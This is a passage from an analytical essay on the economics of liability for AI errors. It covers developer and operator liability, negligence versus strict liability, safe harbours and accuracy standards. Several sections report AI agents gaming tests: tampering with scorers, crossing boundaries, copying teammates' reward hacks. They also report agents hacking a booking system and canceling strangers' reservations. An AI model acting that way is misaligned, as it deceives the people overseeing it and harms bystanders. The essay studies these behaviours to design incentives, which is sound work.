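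A flat penalty does even worse. A fixed sum for each proven failure would have to exceed $50,000 to make the provider start working on cancellations. But L would then be at least $5,000 for a wrong date that does $30 of harm, so the assistant would probably stop giving dates.

Different multipliers solve the problem on paper, but the court would have to know that victims of cancellations get paid a tenth as often as victims of wrong dates. The provider can also influence that figure. Halving the chance that anyone can prove a cancellation saves it as much as halving the cancellations, and keeping fewer logs may be much cheaper than retraining a model. (The same is true in principle of wrong dates, but a provider can't delete its users' screenshots.)

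Some real-world evidence fits this pattern, but none of it is conclusive. OpenAI's filter on Brian Hood's name dealt with one provable falsehood in one product. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the Raines' complaint alleges OpenAI used a technology to block users who wanted copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If true, this fits the model's prediction, because copyright owners are well funded and can prove copying by comparing two texts. But software can recognize copyrighted text more easily than a suicidal teenager, so the cost of detection could also explain the difference.

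Competition counteracts the pattern when misconduct hurts the people who pay for the agent. A business whose coding agent fakes test results can switch to another supplier, so developers have a reason to reduce cheating whether or not anyone sues. Competition gives them much less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers, such as a stranger whose reservation the agent interferes with.

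### Charging for measured misconduct

A regulator could test the models and charge providers for what the tests find, instead of waiting for people to be harmed. Gray Swan's test shows how this might work. According to Faisal, it puts agents through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't.

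| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Suppose the charge is $1 per 1,000 tasks for each percentage point. For every 1,000 tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra's developer would pay 80 cents and Gemini 3.8 Flash's developer would pay $62.80. Nobody has to discover a loss, prove its cause or sue, so the charge stays the same even if few victims are ever compensated. Weil's punitive damages for near misses would also make the company pay while it is still solvent, but they require an accident first.

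The charge would have to reflect how much harm a percentage point does in ordinary use, which no test measures. Cheating on a spreadsheet and breaking into a data portal each count as one run. A model with a lower rate could still be more dangerous if people trust it with more.

The measurements are also imprecise. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1%. The right charge could therefore be anywhere from $1.20 to $7.80 per 1,000 tasks, compared with the travel assistant's entire margin of $4.50.

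Results from different auditors vary by far more than this. Kouremetis lists three figures for cheating on cybersecurity tests: 0.3% of logs in an audit by NIST, the US government's standards agency, 3.4% of successful runs in another study, and 37.1% of passes in his own. The figures cover different models and are shares of different totals, so they don't contradict each other, but a company would argue for the lowest. NIST cautions that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model's behavior. The AI Security Institute likewise treats its results as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cheating.

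Better tests could narrow the disagreement. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one, without a human or AI judge. This gives a more accurate count of how often agents use the planted loopholes, but it doesn't count other ways of cheating.

A rate measured on single agents may also be a poor guide to how agents behave together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. The share that cheated was 94% when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, and still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again,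 compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that runs agents in large teams could therefore pay a low charge and have a high rate of misconduct.

### Training to the test

The most serious objection is that companies would train their models to pass the test rather than to behave well. Suppose a provider's model cheats in 20% of test runs, so the charge is $20 per 1,000 tasks. Better training costs $12 and would cut both the real rate and the measured rate to 5%. Practicing on scenarios that resemble the test costs $2 and would cut only the measured rate to 5%. Either option saves $15 in charges, so the provider chooses the cheaper one, which leaves the real rate unchanged.

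Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes this kind of practice more expensive. If it cost more than $12, the provider would do better to fix the model. But a developer can still guess the types of scenario from the published definition of cheating. Kouremetis found that when instructions ruled out one kind of cheating, some of it moved to another kind. A charge on 25 scenarios could cause the same shift on a larger scale.

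Training against cheating may still reduce misbehavior outside the test. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A developer that stops rewarding cheating in training, for whatever reason, might also prevent some of that misbehavior. A developer that merely teaches its model to recognize the test would not get this benefit.

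The tester's incentives would change too. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. That arrangement is tolerable when a bad score only embarrasses a company. If each percentage point cost millions of dollars, a regulator would need a tester that doesn't work for developers.

Because of these weaknesses, measured rates can't support a charge that rises with each percentage point, but they could support a cruder one. An interval a few points wide can blur the difference between 4.1% and 8.0%, but it can't plausibly explain the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%. A regulator could charge only for models that cheat far more often than their rivals, and check the result with new scenarios after release and a random sample of logs from real use. The logs matter most because a company can prepare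 for them only by making its agents behave well with actual customers.

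## Dividing the cost among developer, operator and user

The developer would pay a charge on measured cheating, because it trained the model. A claim for damages can often be made against others too. If a doctor follows bad advice from an AI, the patient might sue the doctor, the company that made the medical app, or the developer whose model the app uses. Each can prevent some errors, at very different costs, and each can stop selling or using the AI.

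### The least-cost avoider

Calabresi proposed putting the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party who can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose a travel agency answers its customers with a chatbot built on a developer's model. Two of every 1,000 answers give a wrong date, and each error costs a customer $30, for a total of $60. The agency could catch both errors for $4 by comparing the answers with a timetable. The developer could prevent them for $10 with extra training. The customers could check every date themselves, but at 20 cents' worth of time per answer, that would cost $200.

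The agency is the least-cost avoider. If it has to pay for wrong dates, it will spend $4 to avoid paying $60. If the developer has to pay, it will spend $10 on training, unless it can persuade the agency to do the checking. If the customers bear the loss, nobody prevents it, because customers would have to spend $200 worth of time to avoid $60 of harm.

The party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost can change with scale. If a hundred agencies use the same model and one round of training helps them all, the developer's cost falls to 10 cents per 1,000 answers, and the developer becomes the least-cost avoider.

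How liability is divided also affects who will offer the service. If the agency earns only $3 per 1,000 answers, it can't afford its own $4 check and will close the chatbot. A developer that earns $12 could pay for the $10 training and stay. It would keep more money by cutting its fee by a little over $1 so that the agency could afford the check. The economic models below reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about such deals.

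The principle is also limited because it picks one party, while the best result may require both the developer to make errors rarer and the operator to catch some of those that remain.

### A doctor who can check the AI

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this combination. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The expert can first buy a recommendation from an AI and pay to check it. The developer can spend money to make the AI more accurate, but the expert can't see how much it spends.

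The AI's accuracy, r, is the probability that its recommendation rests on sound information. If it does, the recommendation is correct. If it doesn't, the AI is hallucinating and its recommendation is a coin toss, which can still be right by luck. The recommendation is therefore right with probability

(1 + r) / 2

so an accuracy of 0.50 means that it is right 75% of the time.

The paper illustrates the model with example values, stated here in dollars. Operating on a patient is worth $4,000 to the doctor. For 30% of patients, the operation causes $20,000 of harm and also costs the doctor $4,000 in reputation. Checking a recommendation costs $200 and reveals 80% of hallucinations. Without the AI, a doctor who had to pay for the harm wouldn't operate, because the expected loss of $7,200 exceeds the $4,000 gain.

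How a liable doctor uses the AI depends on its accuracy. Below about 0.14, the doctor ignores it and never operates. Between 0.14 and about 0.89, the doctor checks each recommendation to operate and goes ahead if the check finds nothing wrong. Above 0.89, the doctor follows the AI without checking, because hallucinations are too rare to justify the $200 cost of a check. These are also the best choices for society, since a liable doctor bears all the harm as well as the cost of checking.

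But if only the doctor is liable, the developer has no reason to improve the AI. The doctor pays a price based on the accuracy expected from developers who aren't liable, so a developer who spent more on accuracy couldn't charge more.

If the developer is liable instead, it gains from every hallucination it prevents. When the doctor doesn't check, an extra unit of accuracy reduces the developer's expected payments by

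q × H / 2 = 0.3 × $20,000 / 2 = $3,000

where q is the share of patients for whom the operation is harmful. That is $30 for each percentage point of accuracy. If the doctor caught 80% of hallucinations, the developer would gain only $6 per point.

In this example, a doctor who isn't liable follows every recommendation to operate without checking it, because the operation is worth $4,000 and the most the doctor can lose is $4,000 in reputation.

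### Which rule does better

The paper's formulas give the total gain per decision under each rule, after subtracting the harm, the cost of the checks and the developer's investment. The baseline is the AI's accuracy without this investment. Each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, and improvements also cost more when the baseline is higher.

| Baseline accuracy | Doctor liable, accuracy hidden | Developer liable, accuracy hidden | Doctor liable, accuracy visible |
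|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $0 | $0 | $280 |
| 0.20 | $200 | $0 | $530 |
| 0.50 | $1,120 | $990 | $1,330 |
| 0.80 | $2,040 | $2,190 | $2,220 |
| 0.90 | $2,360 | $2,600 | $2,620 |

*Zero means that the doctor doesn't use the AI or the developer doesn't sell it.*

At a baseline of 0.20, compensation and investment together would cost a liable developer more than it could charge, so it doesn't sell the AI until the baseline reaches about 0.23. Up to about 0.65, making the doctor liable gives a larger total, because the doctor's checks prevent more harm than the developer's extra investment would. Above that, making the developer liable gives the larger total.

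De Chiara and colleagues show that this pattern holds generally. Operator liability can be the better rule only where it leads to worthwhile checking, and developer liability is always better once the technology is accurate enough. They conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves. A law based on this conclusion would hold doctors liable at first and later shift the cost to developers.

That would be hard to do by date, because a model's accuracy varies by condition. The same AI may be excellent at diagnosing appendicitis and poor at diagnosing a rare blood disease, so the best rule would differ between two patients seen on the same day.

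The case for holding the doctor liable also depends on the doctor bearing the cost. As the malpractice evidence showed, insurers pay most damages and rarely charge careless doctors more than careful ones in the same area. In this example, a fully insured doctor would follow every recommendation, and a developer that owed nothing would invest nothing. The total gain would then be only $600 at a baseline of 0.50. At 0.20, the doctor would still use the AI even though it would do more harm than good.

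The case for developer liability is even stronger when decisions are less dangerous. If the operation harmed only 10% of patients, the doctor would operate even without the AI. In cases like this, changing who is liable doesn't affect when the doctor checks or operates, so the developer's incentive determines who should be liable.

In the model, a doctor with more to lose in reputation than in the example might also check when the developer is liable. Better checking can then reduce accuracy, because the developer relies on the doctor to catch its errors. A doctor's concern for reputation can also prevent useful operations. If only the developer is liable, the doctor may avoid the AI altogether, knowing that checking will later seem too much trouble.

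### Splitting the liability or making it conditional

On De Chiara and colleagues' numbers, splitting the cost of harm evenly between the doctor and developer does worse than making either pay all of it, although they say sharing the cost would bring part of the benefit of each rule. At a baseline of 0.50, a doctor who pays for half the harm doesn't find checking worthwhile, and a developer that pays for the other half invests only half as much as a fully liable one. The total gain is about $840. If the doctor pays 60%, checking becomes worthwhile and the total rises to about $1,150, slightly more than if the doctor paid everything. A court would need very good information to know that the doctor would find checking worthwhile at 60% but not at 50%.

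Another possibility is that the developer pays if the doctor checked the recommendation, and the doctor pays otherwise. De Chiara and colleagues explained in an April 2026 presentation that this gives the doctor more reason to check than developer liability does, and the developer more reason to invest than operator liability does.

Doctors may run checks only to escape liability. In the example, if a court can see what the check found, the doctor keeps checking until the AI's accuracy reaches about 0.93, although checks stop being worthwhile at 0.89. If the court can see only that the doctor ran a check, the doctor keeps paying $200 for one until accuracy reaches about 0.95. This resembles defensive medicine, except that the doctor ignores the result and operates anyway. Once the AI is so accurate that doctors stop checking, they become liable again and the developer loses its reason to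 invest.

### When the user bears the loss

Many people use a chatbot without a doctor or other operator in between. In the De Chiara model, leaving these users to bear their own losses has the same effect as operator liability. Users have a strong reason to check answers, but the developer has no reason to improve accuracy that users can't observe.

Whether this is sensible depends on how well they can check. If checking costs the same $200, someone who would catch fewer than about 11% of hallucinations should never do it. In that case, making the developer liable never worsens the result, and improves it whenever liability leads the developer to invest.

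OpenAI replied, in effect, that Winters could have checked by seeing a doctor. If a visit costs $200 and catches most errors, he was in much the same position as the surgeon in the example, except that the surgeon knows every recommendation to operate is serious. A chatbot user can't see a doctor about every answer, and a reassuring answer about groin pain is dangerous because it makes a visit seem unnecessary. This favors making developers pay for the harm when a reasonable user would have accepted the reassurance, and leaving users to bear the loss when they ignore a clear instruction to get help.

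### Can buyers see how accurate an AI is?

The case for developer liability in this model depends on the assumption that doctors can't see how accurate the AI is. If they could, they would pay more for a better AI, and the developer would invest exactly as much as the improvement was worth. Operator liability would then be fully efficient, as the last column of the table shows. Hay and Spier reached a similar conclusion in 2005 about products whose users harm other people. But they added that if the users can't afford to pay for the harm, making the manufacturer liable for the shortfall may be desirable.

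De Chiara and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that developers often keep their training data and designs secret. But buyers don't need to know how a developer trained its model if they can measure the results. They can learn something from public tests such as those of Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan, though not how the model performs on their own patients or customers.

A hospital could run its own test on old cases. Suppose one AI is right 98% of the time and another 99%. On 100 cases, the hospital would expect two errors from the first and one from the second, a difference that could easily be luck. On 10,000 cases, it would expect 200 and 100, which luck could hardly explain. A hospital chain can run the larger test, but a village doctor can't, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone finishes.

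Operator liability therefore suits large, expert buyers better than small ones. Publishing reliable accuracy figures would reduce this difference, and would help most when the technology is mediocre. In the example, the result with visible accuracy is about $210 higher than the better of the other two at a baseline of 0.50, but only $20 higher at 0.90.

### When the division changes only the fee

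The De Chiara results conflict with *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, in which a provider that becomes liable for existing accident costs passes them on through its fees. In that paper's model, the provider first chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms next add their own safety training and then compete for customers. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about canceled bookings.

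Suppose the AI saves an agency $10 per 1,000 chats but causes accidents that cost the agency $3. Ignoring the provider's running costs, the agency and the provider have $7 to share. With equal bargaining power each gets $3.50, so the agency pays the provider a fee of $3.50. Now suppose the law makes the provider pay $2 of the $3. Before the fee, the agency is $2 better off and the provider is $2 worse off, but they still have $7 to share. The fee therefore rises to $5.50, and each again ends up with $3.50.

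The provider's reason to invest in safety doesn't change either. If it can cut the cost of accidents from $3 to $2, it and the agency have one more dollar to share, and it gets 50 cents of that whoever is liable. It will pay for the improvement only if that costs less than 50 cents per agency, although the provider and the agency together would gain $1. The agencies would all be better off if they paid the provider to do more, but this doesn't happen when each negotiates its fee separately.

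The result depends on the agencies seeing the improvement before they agree on a fee. If they can't, they won't pay for it, and the division of liability matters again. A provider that bears two-thirds of the accident costs gains 67 cents from a one-dollar reduction in them, while a provider that bears none gains nothing. The columns of the earlier table differ in whether the agencies can see the improvement beforehand.

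The paper also assumes that a liable provider bargains over each firm's safety effort as well as the fee. A developer can probably require a travel agency to install a filter, but would struggle to prove that a doctor read a recommendation carefully. De Chiara and colleagues therefore doubt that contracts could undo a bad division of liability. They also note that some laws forbid companies to contract out of product liability.

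The total bill must also stay the same. If a small startup goes bankrupt and the AI developer doesn't, moving liability to the developer creates a payment that nobody would otherwise have made. The same is true if victims find the developer easier to identify or sue. In either case the change adds liability, which the paper finds can raise or lower safety spending.

The October model fits a large airline that tests an AI for months and negotiates a contract with its developer. The De Chiara model better fits a solo lawyer who pays a monthly subscription and accepts the standard terms. Courts could reasonably focus on cases where one side had no real chance to test or bargain, and let large companies divide the cost themselves.

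### Reputation without damages

Developers and operators may not need the threat of a lawsuit to be careful if customers leave after a bad answer. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model AI agents that buy answers from a developer's model, check them and resell them. In their setup, customers can't see how much an agent checks, but they notice a hallucination and never come back.

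The agent compares the cost of checking now with the profit it would lose later. If it puts no value on the future, it doesn't check. If it does care about the future, customers still have to pay it more than its costs to get it to check, because otherwise it would have no future profit to lose.

In the paper's numerical example, a model hallucinates 20% of the time and costs the agent 5 cents per answer. When most customers care a lot about accuracy, the agent spends about 49 cents checking each answer, which reduces the hallucination rate to about 5% by the paper's formula. (The text says below 2%, which doesn't follow from the values given.) The price has to be about 87 cents, including 33 cents of profit, because at a lower price the agent would do better to skip the checks and keep the money until a customer caught it.

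Checking increases with the share of customers who suffer badly from errors, so the model predicts more careful and expensive services in law and medicine. Once these customers exceed about 26% of the market, the agent also switches to a better AI model, which hallucinates 13% of the time and costs 30 cents.

Reputation works well here because customers notice every hallucination. If they noticed only one in ten, the same level of checking would require a profit of about $1.87 per answer. A correct answer is worth only $1 to an ordinary customer, so the agent would check much less. Customers who blame the railway for a wrong date from the travel assistant put no pressure on the assistant's provider.

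The model also assumes that the person who buys the answer suffers from the error, which isn't true when an agent cancels a stranger's reservation. Damages are therefore most useful for errors that customers overlook and for harm to outsiders.

### How mock jurors divide the fault

In an American trial, a jury may decide how much of the fault belongs to each party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, published in November 2026, tested how people do this when an AI is involved. The participants were 199 Americans recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each judged two of four invented cases, giving 398 verdicts in total.

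In one case, a restaurant owner gives an AI system the password to a server he shares with a neighbor's electronics store, and asks it to fix his slow website. The AI deletes data more than a week old, most of which belongs to the store, and the neighbor loses $100,000. The other cases involve a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a diet plan and a leaked manuscript.

The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that ran it. They then learned that an AI can't legally be at fault and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they saw how their percentages would affect what each party paid.

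Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 36% blamed the AI itself in at least one. They blamed it most often for the leaked manuscript (40% of verdicts) and the deleted records (37%), where the company had contributed to the harm.

When participants could no longer assign blame to the AI, its share often moved to people other than the company. The victim or the user received a larger share than before in 71 of 97 such verdicts, or 73%. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because scaling the remaining shares up to 100% raises each of them. Three participants first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them then gave the AI's 15% to the company. Another scaled up the other three shares in proportion, which raised the victim's to 12%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and cut the company's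 to 30%.

After allowing for proportional scaling, the study still found that fault shifted toward the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). For a $100,000 loss, the third participant's change would reduce the victim's compensation by $15,000 where the law deducts the victim's share of fault. It would also reduce the company's share, although this participant had originally blamed the company's AI as well.

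The participants did consider who could have prevented the harm. With the AI removed, in 84% of comparisons they assigned at least as much fault to the party they thought had more of a duty or ability to prevent it as to the other party. Random shares would have done so in 58%. This partly resembles looking for the least-cost avoider, but it doesn't involve comparing the cost of each precaution.

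Seeing the financial consequences changed few verdicts. Some American rules depend on a threshold, such as making a defendant with at least 51% of the fault pay everything the victim is owed. Participants who were told about such a threshold moved 10 of 258 verdicts across it, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that wasn't told. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%. Across all the rules, participants were 3.9 percentage points more likely to end on the side of a threshold that favored the victim (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

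If real jurors behave similarly, companies will sometimes pay less than their systems' share of the blame, which lowers L. But the participants worked alone, while a real jury hears lawyers and deliberates. The company in each case had also developed the AI it ran, so the study doesn't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and an operator. According to the paper, those two will probably settle this by contract, which again raises the question of whether the smaller one can bargain.

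### Open-weight models

A developer with no customer has no one to bargain with over how to divide the cost. For example, an open-weight developer may earn nothing when a clinic downloads and uses its model.

Suppose the surgeon's AI had a baseline accuracy of 0.90 and its developer gave it away. If the developer were liable, it would lose about $180 per decision even after making the best investment in accuracy, since it would have no revenue to cover the cost. It would therefore do better not to publish the model, even though the model could have produced a total gain of about $2,600 per decision. Suppliers of implant materials left the market because of a similar mismatch between what they earned and what they might have to pay.

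Making the operator liable has fewer drawbacks with an open-weight model than with a closed one. A hospital can test an open-weight model on its own cases, keep using the version it tested and train it further, so it can do much of the developer's work as well as its own.

But hospitals that each train the model separately don't benefit from a developer improving it once for everybody. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that firms using an open-weight model generally get less safety training in total than those that benefit from a provider's investment. The open-weight alternative doesn't change the amount of safety training for firms that stay with the paid provider.

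Operator liability also fails when the operator is a person with no money who uses the model to hurt someone. The developer can't monitor such people or withdraw their copies, so it can reduce the danger only before it publishes the model. If it had to pay for every later misuse, it would probably stop publishing models, even those that do far more good than harm. A narrower rule would make it pay only for dangers it could have found and reduced at a reasonable cost before release.

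Some developers of open-weight models also sell access to those models on their own servers. They earn revenue from that service and can change the model it runs, so they should pay for harm caused through it on the same terms as any other provider.

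## Legal rules that set the cost: strict liability, negligence, safe harbours and accuracy standards

Legislatures decide who can sue over a harmful AI output, what the claimant has to prove and which companies are exempt, but they usually leave the amount a company should pay to the courts. These rules still have a large effect on the liability cost, L, because they change the chance that a provider pays at all.

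### Strict liability and negligence on the same numbers

Under strict liability, the travel assistant's provider pays $5.09 per 1,000 answers against a margin of $4.50, so it closes unless it can raise its price. Under negligence, if the court sets the standard of care at the correct level, $4.09 of mitigation, the provider stays open with a profit of 41 cents, and the victims bear the remaining $1.00 of harm.

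Negligence does better here because the service is worth having. But it would also keep a service open when its costs exceed its value, much as it leads to too many trips in Shavell's taxi example. The assistant that barely improved on a railway timetable cost 19 cents more than it was worth, but under negligence its provider would still earn 41 cents and keep offering it.

The court also has to find the right standard. Suppose it requires too much or too little mitigation, and a provider that falls short of that requirement must compensate every victim in full.

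| Mitigation the court requires | Errors left | Harm to victims | Provider's profit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 0.27 | $8.12 | $2.50 | $0.38 |
| $3.00 | 0.10 | $2.99 | $1.50 | $4.51 |
| $4.09 | 0.03 | $1.00 | $0.41 | $5.41 |
| $4.50 | 0.02 | $0.67 | $0 | $5.33 |
| $5.00, provider closes | none | $0 | $0 | $0 |

*All figures are per 1,000 answers.*

Setting the standard at $3.00 instead of $4.09 costs the public 90 cents, while setting it at $5.00 costs the public the whole $5.41. A court that is unsure where to set the standard should therefore lean towards a lower figure, though not as low as $2.00.

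A provider that doesn't know the standard has a reason to overspend on preventing errors. If it spends $4.00 and the court required $4.09, it owes $1.10 for its remaining errors and loses 60 cents instead of earning 41. To avoid that loss, it may spend up to its full $4.50 in revenue. This jump in liability mostly disappears if the provider has to pay only for the errors that another nine cents of spending would have prevented, because those cause about 10 cents of harm. Negligence law does require that causal link in principle, but a traveler who was given one wrong date would struggle to prove it.

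Victims who never claim are still a problem under negligence. If one in ten receives $30, a provider that ignores the standard expects to spend $1.79 on mitigation and $1.00 on damages, which is $1.30 less than complying would cost. At that award, it complies only if more than about 37% of victims collect, that is, if L exceeds about $11.

### What counts as reasonable care

Judging whether an AI developer took reasonable care is harder than judging a taxi driver, who can be compared with other drivers. Few outsiders understand a developer's choices about training data, tests and filters, and the accepted practice may change before the case reaches trial. Companies' own published safety protocols can provide a standard. After a fight over California's SB-1047, a bill on frontier AI, state legislators moved away from liability and towards transparency, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).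 Bills in California, New York and Michigan would require major developers to publish their protocols for assessing and reducing risks. A claimant could then show that a company broke its own protocol, which is much easier than proving what a good protocol would contain. However, a company can lower its risk in court by promising less.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, nevertheless defends negligence as the main basis for claims over general-purpose models. Apart from the benefits that developers can't collect, the main reason is that negligence is flexible. These models can act as speakers, tools and agents in almost any field, and a general standard can apply to all of these uses.

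Ramakrishnan would add two doctrines. The first would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Under existing law, a stranger who loses only money often has no negligence claim, so the extension would matter to the traveler whose reservation the assistant canceled. The second is a malfunction doctrine borrowed from product liability. If a model's behavior closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, the claimant could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

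The malfunction doctrine would raise the chance of compensation more for misconduct than for ordinary mistakes. In the earlier example, the travel assistant's provider did nothing to reduce its two wrongful cancellations per million tasks, because only 1% of victims received compensation. If the doctrine doubled that share to 2%, mitigation would become profitable, but cancellations would fall only to about 1.7 per million tasks. The doctrine is a rule about evidence, so it can't help most victims, who still wouldn't know that an AI had canceled their reservation.

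It might also catch careful developers. Even the best model in Gray Swan's tests cheated in 0.8% of runs, so current precautions don't prevent all misconduct. A developer could still show the jury what precautions it took, but it would have to pay for a trial each time. The implant suppliers left their market over legal costs even though DuPont won every trial.

Like Henderson and colleagues, Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating their models, even though the public depends on developers to discover new dangers. Ramakrishnan thinks no change in the liability rule would fix this and instead proposes regulation before release, with the government or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly.

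### Strict liability for catastrophes

Supporters of strict liability can argue that it spares courts from having to define reasonable care and that developers gain from any cheap precaution, including those courts don't know about. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

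The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a template that any state legislature could adopt, would make developers of frontier models strictly liable only for catastrophic harm. It treats developing these models as an ultra-hazardous activity, the category courts use for blasting with explosives. Its findings state that no victim or downstream business could absorb or insure such a loss. The travel assistant's wrong dates would stay under ordinary law, so the template poses little threat to everyday services.

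But strict liability's incentive is weakest for catastrophes, because of the insolvency limit. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion disaster, a precaution was worth only half as much to the developer under strict liability as under negligence. The template's strength is that victims wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a company that may no longer exist. To make the developer more careful as well, a state would probably have to add compulsory insurance or payments for near misses.

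The Future of Life Institute's companion template, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), falls between the two rules. A claimant would have to show that the model was defective, and the template lists factors for deciding whether it was. The stated reason for the template is that courts have reached inconsistent results when applying rules written for tangible goods to software.

### When a user does the wrong

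Under a federal policy framework that The Fulcrum describes as "light-touch", developers should not be responsible for a third party's misuse of their models, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. The case for this view is that someone who uses a model to commit fraud chose to do wrong, while the developer sees a request that may look just like an honest one.

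Suppose one request in a million to a general-purpose assistant helps a fraudster steal $10,000. That comes to $10 of harm per 1,000 requests. A filter costing $1 would stop half of it. The assistant has the same $4.50 margin and provides the same $10.50 of benefit as the travel assistant.

If the developer is liable for all misuse, its cheapest option is to spend $1 on the filter and pay for the remaining $5 of harm. It can't afford the $6 total, so it closes, and the public loses a service worth $4.50 more than it would have cost. If the developer owes nothing, it stays open but has no reason to install the filter, and the service is worth only 50 cents more than it costs. Suing the fraudster is no substitute, because the money is usually gone. A negligence rule that requires the filter works best on these numbers, because the developer installs it and still earns $3.50.

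Exempting developers from liability for misuse is therefore hard to justify where a cheap precaution exists. The exemption also depends on a clear distinction between a user's wrongdoing and the model's own actions. The Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class didn't ask an agent to hack the booking system. If the developer can call the hack misuse, nobody may have to pay for the harm.

### Safe harbours for audited companies

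A safe harbour protects developers from some legal claims if they take certain precautions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments license private bodies to certify developers who meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort claims over users' misuse of their models, but not from claims under civil rights or consumer protection laws. In the fraud example, the certifier would check that the filter was in place, and the developer would know before any lawsuit that the filter was enough to qualify for protection.

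Several certifiers would compete, each with its own technical standards. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants competition to show which approaches work best. Certification would cover the company instead of a particular model, because developers now update their models almost every week.

Competition among certifiers could also lower standards, because certifiers need customers and developers will prefer the one that requires the least. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the government would have to notice that a certifier had become lenient. It may lack the technical staff to do so, which was one reason for using private bodies.

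A voluntary safe harbour also attracts providers only if they face enough liability outside it. Suppose a broader version protected the travel assistant's provider from every claim once it spent $4.09 on mitigation. If one victim in ten claims, the provider expects to spend only $2.79 outside the harbour, so it stays out. It would join if L outside the harbour exceeded about $11, before counting the cost of the audit. Legislators who weaken liability in general therefore also reduce the incentive to seek certification.

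Audits cost large companies less per answer. The provider has 41 cents left per 1,000 answers after its mitigation, so it can afford a $1 million annual audit only if it produces about 2.5 billion answers a year. A smaller provider with the same error rate would have to go without protection or close.

Developers may soon face audits in any case. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Once a company must pay for an audit anyway, the public gets less in return for giving up legal claims against it.

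### No-fault funds

A safe harbour leaves some victims with no one they could usefully sue. A no-fault fund, like the one for vaccine injuries, would compensate them without requiring proof of negligence. It could also compensate the many people whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. For example, a traveler misled by a chatbot could submit a screenshot and the ticket and receive $30. The provider would pay a levy known in advance and would no longer risk being bankrupted by its first trial.

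If the law required the travel assistant's provider to spend $4.09 on mitigation and pay $1.00 into the fund for the remaining harm, its total cost would be $5.09 and it would leave the market, as it would under strict liability. Taxpayers could cover the $1.00 instead, but the 60-cent subsidy from the earlier example achieves the same result for less.

A flat levy also gives providers no incentive to reduce errors, as the vaccine tax showed. Basing the levy on measured errors would restore that incentive but would also bring back the problems of testing.

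Deciding whom to pay would be harder than it is for vaccines. The official table of vaccine injuries works because a particular reaction within a few days of a dose is good evidence of the cause. When a chatbot gives someone the wrong train date, the evidence is at least as good. But no comparable table exists for a delusion that grew over months of conversation, so a fund would either reject many genuine victims or pay for illnesses that a chatbot didn't cause. A fund would work best for small, provable errors, which are also the ones providers already know most about reducing.

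### Accuracy standards by field of use

All these rules wait for somebody to suffer a loss. A regulator could instead limit how often a model may be wrong. Lu (2025), in *Maximum Hallucination Standards for Domain-Specific Large Language Models*, argues that the limit should differ by field. Lu's model concerns entrepreneurs who buy a general-purpose model and adapt it to one field, such as medicine or law. The best error rate is the one at which

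cost of preventing one more error = what buyers would pay to avoid it + the damage it does to others

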